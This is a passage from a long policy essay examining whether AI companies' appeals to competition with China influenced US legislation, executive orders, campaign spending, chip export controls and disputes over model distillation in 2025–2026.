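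Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. He had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on the state's AI industry, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill. The companies may well have influenced him through their importance to California's economy, but that would have mattered just as much if China had no AI industry.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

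In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving some federal broadband money, because the Senate's budget rules allow only provisions that affect spending or revenue.

Trade associations argued for the ban partly by citing China. The Verge Today reports that NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, was among those arguing that a patchwork of state rules could hold back a young industry and threaten American competitiveness with China. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had heard a similar argument in private. An aide told Axios that the companies and venture capitalists Murphy met in Silicon Valley that March made it clear that everything was worth it to win against China.

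Murphy was unconvinced, and later called the idea that regulation would make America lose the race to China a "fraud". He wrote that it was plain from his meetings with the companies that they were hurrying "to beat each other to the market". He agreed that America should want to lead in AI, but thought it needed regulation to do so.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, though the opposition was less united than the margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted some state laws. She abandoned it when she decided that the exemptions would not protect children and musicians well enough. After that the ban had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote shows that senators who believed the China argument could not turn it into a majority, but not that all 99 rejected it.

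The ban's breadth made it hard to defend. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted that year. Its members worried about inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes, and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban, since their states had passed such laws. A law that protects a singer's voice from imitation does little to slow a lab trying to stay ahead of DeepSeek, but supporters of the ban were asking senators to give up laws like that along with any that might slow one.

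### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a second AI safety bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. In between, DeepSeek had released R1 and Chinese models had come closer to American ones, so fear of China was a stronger reason to veto a bill in 2025 than in 2024. If that fear had caused the first veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the legislation changed more than Governor Newsom's position did. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended this kind of transparency. SB 53 does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had made similar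 commitments to the federal government or in Europe.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker version that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the highest fine to $3 million. The argument about competition with China may have contributed, but the reason Hochul gave was that New York and California would now have a common standard.

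By the following spring, OpenAI had come to favor that idea. It backed the similar Illinois bill, SB 315, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws and "de facto create a national standard", Axios reports. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state rules.

This is hard to reconcile with what Lehane wrote in March 2025. One of his reasons for preemption was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which is also true of the Illinois bill. Matching state laws do remove the cost of complying with fifty different ones. OpenAI therefore seems to have objected mainly to inconsistent or demanding state laws, with the advantage to China a secondary concern.

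### From the defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws. They considered adding the ban to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), who studied the failure of the first attempt for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Trump supported them on social media, writing that the country needed one federal standard and that without it "China will easily catch us" (quoted in Feedbagel, *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*).

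On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption of state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), although a defence bill ought to suit an argument about a foreign rival. The president, his AI adviser David Sacks, Scalise himself and a powerful group of technology companies had all wanted the provision, and Republicans controlled both houses.

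Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the failure of preemption to the content of the proposals. Cruz and Scalise had twice tried to block state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard in their place, and both attempts caused an uproar. On this account, members of Congress could agree that America was in a race and still refuse to leave AI almost unregulated.

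Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order signed on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order described the United States as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. Trump also asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state child-safety laws. That exemption suggests that the White House had learned from the Senate vote.

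The China argument more plausibly influenced Trump's order, because he made it himself three weeks before signing. Whether companies persuaded him is less clear. They wanted the order, and Sacks, an investor in several of them, helped shape it, but Trump had opposed AI regulation since his 2024 campaign. The order also had limited effect, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order.

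### The preemption bills of 2026

The next serious attempt at preemption did include a federal standard. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the 269-page bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. It would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the sponsors described as "federalized".

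In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. Companies that broke the safety rules could pay up to $1 million a day. They would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

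Obernolte and Trahan promoted the bill in softer language than Trump had used. Obernolte said it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan hoped it would let the country set the global standard. These appeals to American leadership are close to the China argument, but the sponsors talked at least as much about protecting workers and the public.

House Democrats still rejected the proposal within hours, Tech Times reports, and some safety groups liked the federal rules but not the loss of state ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

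By late September Congress had run out of time before the midterms. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a weak one on data centres' electricity costs. Preemption of state AI laws had gained some Democratic sponsors once real safety rules were added, but not enough support to pass quickly.

### The order that Trump postponed

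The best evidence that the argument can work comes from May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, who spent weeks drafting an executive order on testing such models. The order would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participation would have been voluntary and that at least two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated support.

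Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May, but he called it off when executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony, and he gave China as the reason. He told reporters that he didn't like certain aspects of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker".

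Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said that they and others had persuaded the White House to stop the order, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly denied pressing for this.

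Sacks had left his White House job in March but still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to *Politico*'s account, which Kahn summarizes, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow the release of new models. He also feared that a later administration could make the tests compulsory. The objections in that account are about licensing, though Sacks may well have mentioned China too, since he believes that regulation could make America lose the race.

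Trump had already made the China argument about state laws in November, so he hardly needed to hear it from anyone else. One of Axios' sources explained the delay more simply, saying that the president "just hates regulation". Officials also disagreed with one another. The draft gave the Treasury a leading role that puzzled people in the industry, and the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

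Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order after all. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits its revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, together with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to a draft *Politico* had published the day after the postponement. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the government would get up to 30 days with a new model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary would have a say in the testing arrangements. Some industry officials had wanted the period cut to 14 days.

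The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not name China. It refers to "global AI dominance" and to protecting American technology from theft by adversaries, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

China's position cannot have changed much in twelve days. If testing frontier models had endangered the American lead, a 30-day review would have endangered it too, though by less. Trump's reason for postponing the order therefore explains the shorter review better than the delay. Sacks and the others who called very likely caused the delay and probably helped to shorten the review, but it is much less certain whether they needed to mention China to do so.

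The order also did not settle how the administration would treat frontier models. It disclaimed licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's Fable 5. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials also circulated a draft order that summer to create a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but that it stalled. In mid-September Trump again said that he worried about giving up America's edge over China. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he acknowledged the need for some regulation but offered no specifics, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Two weeks later the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super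 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

### The campaign money

Companies and their investors also tried to influence who would make these decisions. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, received more than $140 million. In 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group supports candidates through one committee for Republican primaries and another for Democratic ones.

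By 26 October 2026 the group had spent about $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election. Nearly a quarter of this, $8.16 million, went on opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana carried as *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, complained that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China".

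Leading the Future did not rely on the China argument with voters. One of its advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the group's donors. The advertisement makes sense in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where immigration enforcement is very unpopular, but the group would presumably have talked about China if it had believed that would win votes there.

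Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, supports preemption without new federal protections for consumers because he thinks existing laws on fraud and defective products are enough. In the spring of 2026, Build American AI paid TikTok influencers to describe Chinese AI as a threat. In June, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, linked Build American AI to several fake social media accounts. One of these, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI and posted pro-China opinions and memes encouraging violence against AI. The posts invited people to think that critics of AI were on China's side, a cruder use of China than anything in the companies' submissions to the White House. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

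Meta works mostly at state level. By early 2026 it had committed $65 million to two super PACs it created, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere who share its views. It also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive, Doug Kelly, has said that hurried state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Kelly accused China of running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it".

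Supporters of regulation also have money. Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded a rival network called Public First. Axios describes the two sides as super PACs aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The number of Leading the Future's candidates who won is a poor measure of its influence, because several were sitting members of Congress, such as the Democrats Yvette Clarke and Marilyn Strickland, and sitting members usually win anyway. The group spent $259,000 supporting Obernolte and endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who joined in releasing the Great American AI Act. These politicians may have favoured preemption before they received any help, in which case the group was rewarding a position they already held. The campaign against Bores could have had more effect, because any state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could see that they might be targeted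 too.

### What voters want

Polls suggest that most Americans want the United States to lead in AI and want the government to regulate it. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, about four in five said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About the same share wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The second result is more credible because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want it.

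A RAND survey from the same season found less enthusiasm for American leadership in AI, with 37 percent rating it "critical", according to Roll Call. The stronger word may explain the difference. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities, the latter up 14 points from a year earlier.

Republican voters' views matter most here because Republican politicians most often cite China as a reason to avoid regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed his order. Kahn reports that 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The poll may overstate support, because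 the institute wants such rules and few people will say no to a question about ensuring safety. But more than 60 of Trump's prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking for much the same thing.

These surveys measure what people think, but not whether hearing about China changes their views. To test that, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups about the same rule and tell only one group that the rule might help China. Gallup came closest by mentioning in its question that rules might slow AI development, but it did not tell respondents who might benefit from the delay.

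Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call that talk of a race might energize Republicans and make them more willing to accept data centres. He doubted it would persuade people to pay more for electricity. He said the government had asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, and "voters by and large aren't buying that".

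### Where the argument made a difference

The China argument failed most clearly in Congress. Supporters of preemption used it in July and December 2025, with the president's help the second time, and lost both times. It also failed in the California and New York legislatures, which passed safety bills despite it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a victory for the companies that opposed the bill, but he gave other reasons for it and later signed SB 53, when China was a stronger competitor.

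The argument had more success with Trump. It plausibly contributed to the December 2025 order against state laws. The evidence is stronger that it contributed to the changes in the order on frontier models, because Trump gave China as his reason for them within hours of speaking to people from the industry. Even then, the industry gained only a shorter voluntary review, and two of the leading companies had been willing to accept the original length.

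The difference may be partly because a president can act alone after a few phone calls, while a legislator who wants to block state laws has to win over colleagues who are also hearing from governors, parents, musicians and unions. The China argument offers those groups nothing they want. Trump also agreed with the conclusion before anyone called him. The argument seems to have worked best on someone who already disliked regulation and could cite China to explain his decision.

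Company rivalry can feed rivalry between countries only if the government acts on companies' warnings about Beijing. On domestic rules, companies have delayed and softened some measures, but by the end of 2025 the two largest technology states both had frontier safety laws. Neither had one when OpenAI first asked for federal preemption.

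## Chip exports and model copying: company requests that became measures against China

When a company cites China to escape a state law, the effects fall on Americans, and the Chinese government may hardly notice. A company that asks the US government to block chip sales to China, or to keep Chinese models out of the American market, is asking it to act directly against another country. If competition between companies is changing how the two countries treat each other, the change should be easiest to see in chip exports and model copying, which are also the issues American companies disagree on most.

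### Selling chips to win, and refusing to sell them

Speakers at a Washington conference in September 2025 agreed that America had to beat China in AI but disagreed about whether to sell it chips. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that Dario Amodei called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted American technology "out into the world". Sriram Krishnan of the White House said he measured success by market share, so a chip sold in China would count as a gain for America. Axios called the race an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any position.

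Anthropic argues that China has engineers and electricity but can't yet make enough good AI chips. Amodei told the conference that chips might be the only advantage America still had. On this reasoning, each chip sold to China gives away part of the lead. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs that would buy the chips, and it needs a great many itself. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes AI chips as expensive and in short supply, so American developers may get theirs sooner if fewer go to China.

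The best evidence for Anthropic's side is that Chinese companies go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia's products, which they would have little reason to do if they had a good domestic alternative. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

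Huang argues that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese developers makes them depend on an American supplier. If they can't buy from Nvidia, he says, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the profits to develop better chips that it can sell around the world. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia has a clear financial interest in this argument, since it would make the sales.

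Nvidia can point to what China achieved under the controls. DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after Washington first restricted chip sales, and Chinese chipmakers have been expanding research and production. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of both governments, calls this a catch-22, in which either DeepSeek managed without American chips and the controls were pointless, or it got the chips illegally and the controls failed to keep them out. These two options leave out DeepSeek's own account, which is that it used chips Nvidia had sold legally before the rules tightened.

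Amodei and Huang could agree on all of this evidence and still disagree about policy. Their dispute is partly about how fast AI will advance, and each company's forecast suits its business. Refusing to sell chips to China may slow Chinese labs this year but strengthen Chinese chipmakers five years from now. That is worthwhile if AI will transform the balance of power very soon, as Amodei expects, but not if it will spread gradually, like earlier technologies.

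### From the diffusion rule to the H200

Companies first disagreed over the diffusion rule of January 2025, which capped chip exports. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted looser caps, while Anthropic warned that chips could reach China through small orders. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying.

The caps therefore never applied to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Chinese developers have reportedly been using advanced American chips remotely in all three countries, as Senator Tim Scott complained at the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic's warning about leaks now seems more justified than it did then, although a cap on purchases would not have controlled who used the chips remotely.

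The next fight was over the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to restrict it, and in April the administration blocked its sale to China. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because the leaders of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had asked for the same thing in January.

Nvidia's influence on the decision to drop the ban is clearer. Phenomenal World reports that it took personal lobbying by Huang to persuade Trump that summer. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China had none. According to the same essay, as recently as March no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American AI hardware.

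The administration then planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from such sales. This is hard to justify on either company's theory, because a fee would not reduce any danger the chips pose to the country, and there is little reason to tax the sales if they strengthen America. Former officials from Trump's first term joined security experts in calling the reversal "a strategic misstep".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the policy on CNBC with a version of Huang's argument, saying he wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". In China, where people still remember the opium trade, officials quickly told developers not to buy the H20, at least partly because of Lutnick's remark. The relaxation that Nvidia had lobbied for thus helped cause a new Chinese restriction.

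Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to limit chip sales to China through the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to Chinese ones. Banks presented this as putting America first. Nvidia campaigned against the bill and blamed it on "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, though Banks was a conservative concerned about China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

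*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House supported Nvidia's effort to remove the measure. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. His figure may be right, but the money alone can't explain the result, since the president's opposition would have endangered the measure anyway.

The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. He had met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang and that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba,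 Tencent and ByteDance.

H200 sales in China began slowly, making up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia was selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation there. But Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, and in November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

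That fits poorly with Nvidia's theory that China will stay dependent on American chips if America keeps selling them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chipmakers. Huang could answer that China learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, it may be too late for reopened sales to restore the dependence he wants.

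### How the policy turned in November 2026

Huang resigned in November 2026, partly over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips. He has since told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, but did not say why. Huang returned to his job before the end of the month.

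The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department filed a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption from the five-country requirement, subject to reporting, so an American cloud company building in Malaysia may have an advantage over a Malaysian one.

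The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Kress expected demand for newer chips elsewhere to make up for the loss. Even so, the size of the estimate suggests why Nvidia cared so much about where it could sell its chips.

Officials had been expected to act on remote access for some time, but the timing was partly due to the Huang scandal. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* describing the "long-awaited" rule as the latest sign of how the affair was influencing policy. Oddly, the Commerce Department's own export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written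 the rule and directed its release. Lutnick, who runs Commerce, had publicly defended selling chips to China.

Anthropic had argued for years that China was evading the export controls, and may have helped persuade officials. But a personal scandal that made smuggling front-page news probably had more effect on when they acted.

The administration has both tightened and relaxed its policy on China, and companies' requests are only one influence on that policy. In September 2025 the government extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027.

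### The bills before Congress

Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act, which he got into the Senate's defence bill that July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). According to Faisal, the act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limit remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The ban would not cover the H200, because it is one generation older than Blackwell.

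Two more bills are attached to the same defence package. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and give allies 150 days to adopt similar controls. Its main targets are Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the act so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

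Roll Call reports that the industry, with the notable exception of Anthropic, lobbied hard against the bills. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter to congressional leaders warning that even "creating the impression" of government control over American technology would do harm. The groups said the bills would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Senator Chuck Schumer, speaking in favor of the bills, accused Trump of giving China the technology it needed "to win the AI race".

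The argument about foreign buyers' trust deserves more weight than the slogan. A customer in Brazil may well hesitate to buy a chip that reports its location to its American maker. But chips are being smuggled, and neither Nvidia nor the government can easily trace one after several resales. Nvidia has since partly conceded this by announcing that certain cloud customers outside the United States must use its tracking software.

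When Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, almost everyone used the China argument. Scott, the Republican chairman, said that losing the race was "not an option". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit. Huang himself said that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

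Huang went on to say that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first". The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought a year earlier, would have required something very close to that. Banks asked how Huang could now support a bill his company had lobbied against, and Huang said he did not recall the comment.

Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed, approved all three bills shortly before the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting *Politico*, says this was the first time he had signalled support. On 5 December the bills were still not law. The January rule still allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, though Nvidia was making none, and the remote-access rule was in force. The committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

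Trump's position remains hard to predict, and a company he is friendly with can still lose the policy it wants. In November, his administration was tightening chip rules while he was phoning Huang, who was briefly away from Nvidia. Huang says Trump called twice. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

### Complaints about distillation

Distillation gives AI developers a more direct grievance against Chinese companies. A lab that trains its model on an American model's answers may pay for those answers, but it doesn't pay for the research that made them good.

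Within ten days of R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It gave information to the House select committee, which concluded in April that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. The committee also found that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Phenomenal World. In February 2026, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models and disguising where its requests came from.

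The same month, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three in Washington, accounted for roughly 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

A small number of exchanges can still be valuable. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its R1 model, to make smaller models much better at reasoning. But Anthropic's total doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved any Chinese model, and its developer's other data and methods may have mattered more.

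By July 2026, Anthropic was alleging distillation on a much larger scale. Seth quotes Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic as saying that "virtually all of China's leading labs" were distilling American models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. His figure of millions of closed accounts a week far exceeds the 24,000 Anthropic had reported in total five months earlier. Distillation may have grown that much, or Anthropic may have begun counting accounts that only helped with it. Outsiders can't tell which, because only the company sees the traffic.

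DeepSeek denied part of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's account of R1. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. This could plausibly explain some accidental copying, but it does not address OpenAI's claim about disguised accounts or Anthropic's later figures.

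It is awkward for American companies to call model copying theft. OpenAI has told the government that training on other people's books and articles without permission is fair use, yet it objects when DeepSeek trains on its models' answers. The two positions are compatible in law because OpenAI's customers agree to terms that forbid using its outputs to build rival models, while a newspaper may have no contract with OpenAI. Writers whose work was used without permission may still find this distinction unsatisfying.

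Trump took up the complaint in general terms in his executive order of June 2026, which mentioned protecting American technology from theft by adversaries. Chhabra, however, used distillation to argue for tighter export controls, and the three bills in the defence package concern chips, tracking and chipmaking machines. Limiting chips could leave a Chinese lab with less computing power to train on Claude's answers, but it would not stop the lab from collecting them. It would also hold back Chinese labs that never used distillation.

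### Calls to keep Chinese models out

In March 2025, OpenAI went beyond asking for protection against copying and urged the US government to consider banning Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). OpenAI wrote that the government should ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI".

There is a reasonable security case for some limits. A user who types into DeepSeek's app sends data to a company subject to Chinese law, and several states and federal agencies had already barred the app from official devices. The case is weaker for a model that an American business downloads and runs on its own computers, since the data can stay there. Such a model could still have hidden flaws or a political slant, but a customer can test for those, and a rule for power stations or defence contractors would cover the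 worst risks without a general ban.

A general ban on Chinese models would help companies that charge for their own. R1 was free to download, which put pressure on the price OpenAI could charge for similar abilities. Anthropic and Google would also gain, and Meta might too if customers turned to American open models. Start-ups and researchers who build on Chinese models would pay more or switch to less suitable ones. Nvidia has less to gain because it can sell chips to people running models from any country. Huang told the Senate that open models were important to America's "freedom to innovate".

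Companies don't always take the position that serves their interests. In July 2026, Amodei rejected a ban on open models, even though Anthropic competes with those models and warns about Chinese AI more insistently than almost anyone.

### One complaint, from injury to Beijing's reply

Anthropic's complaint about distillation can be followed almost to Beijing through events in mid-July 2026. Chhabra spoke at the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July. Banks's success with the AI Overwatch Act became public the same day, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described China's reaction by 17 July.

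| Step | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial injury | Chinese labs trained their models on Claude's answers | Anthropic reported it from its own records, and the size of its loss is inferred |
| Security claim | Chhabra said distillation had cost America part of its lead | Documented, in public |
| Request to the state | Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and stayed out of the industry's campaign against the chip bills | Documented by Seth and Roll Call |
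| State measure | The Senate's defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act | The measure is documented, but Anthropic's part in it is inferred |
| Chinese response | Beijing denounced the chip measures | The statement is documented, but any change in Chinese policy because of it is not |

The link between the request and the measure is the weakest part of the account on the American side. Chhabra's speech can't have caused a decision that became public the same day. Anthropic had been making similar arguments for much longer, but Banks had wanted to restrict chip sales since at least 2025, before Anthropic published its figures on distillation. Warren and Schumer also supported the restrictions. Congress would probably have considered similar restrictions even if Anthropic had said nothing.

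Anthropic may still have made the bills easier to pass. Without it, senators would have faced a nearly united industry telling them that controls would make America lose the AI race. Anthropic said the opposite, so senators could cite a leading AI company that opponents could not easily accuse of misunderstanding the technology.

The evidence that a company changed policy is stronger in Nvidia's case. Its chief executive personally lobbied the president before the reversals on the H20 and the H200, both of which loosened the controls on China. The company with the best-documented influence over chip policy was therefore asking Washington to treat China less harshly, the opposite of what one would expect from the coupling claim. Lutnick's remark about addiction shows that even a concession can antagonize Beijing, but badly explained sales alone would not amount to a security dilemma driven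 by companies.

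## Whether domestic rules would cost the United States its lead

With export controls, Washington tries to slow China down. Companies that cite China against domestic rules are worried about slowing America down, and their case rests on claims they seldom spell out. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes strategic sense only if all of these are true:

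1. Moving faster now gives a country a lead that its rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Being first adds more to a country's security than releasing powerful AI with little oversight takes away.

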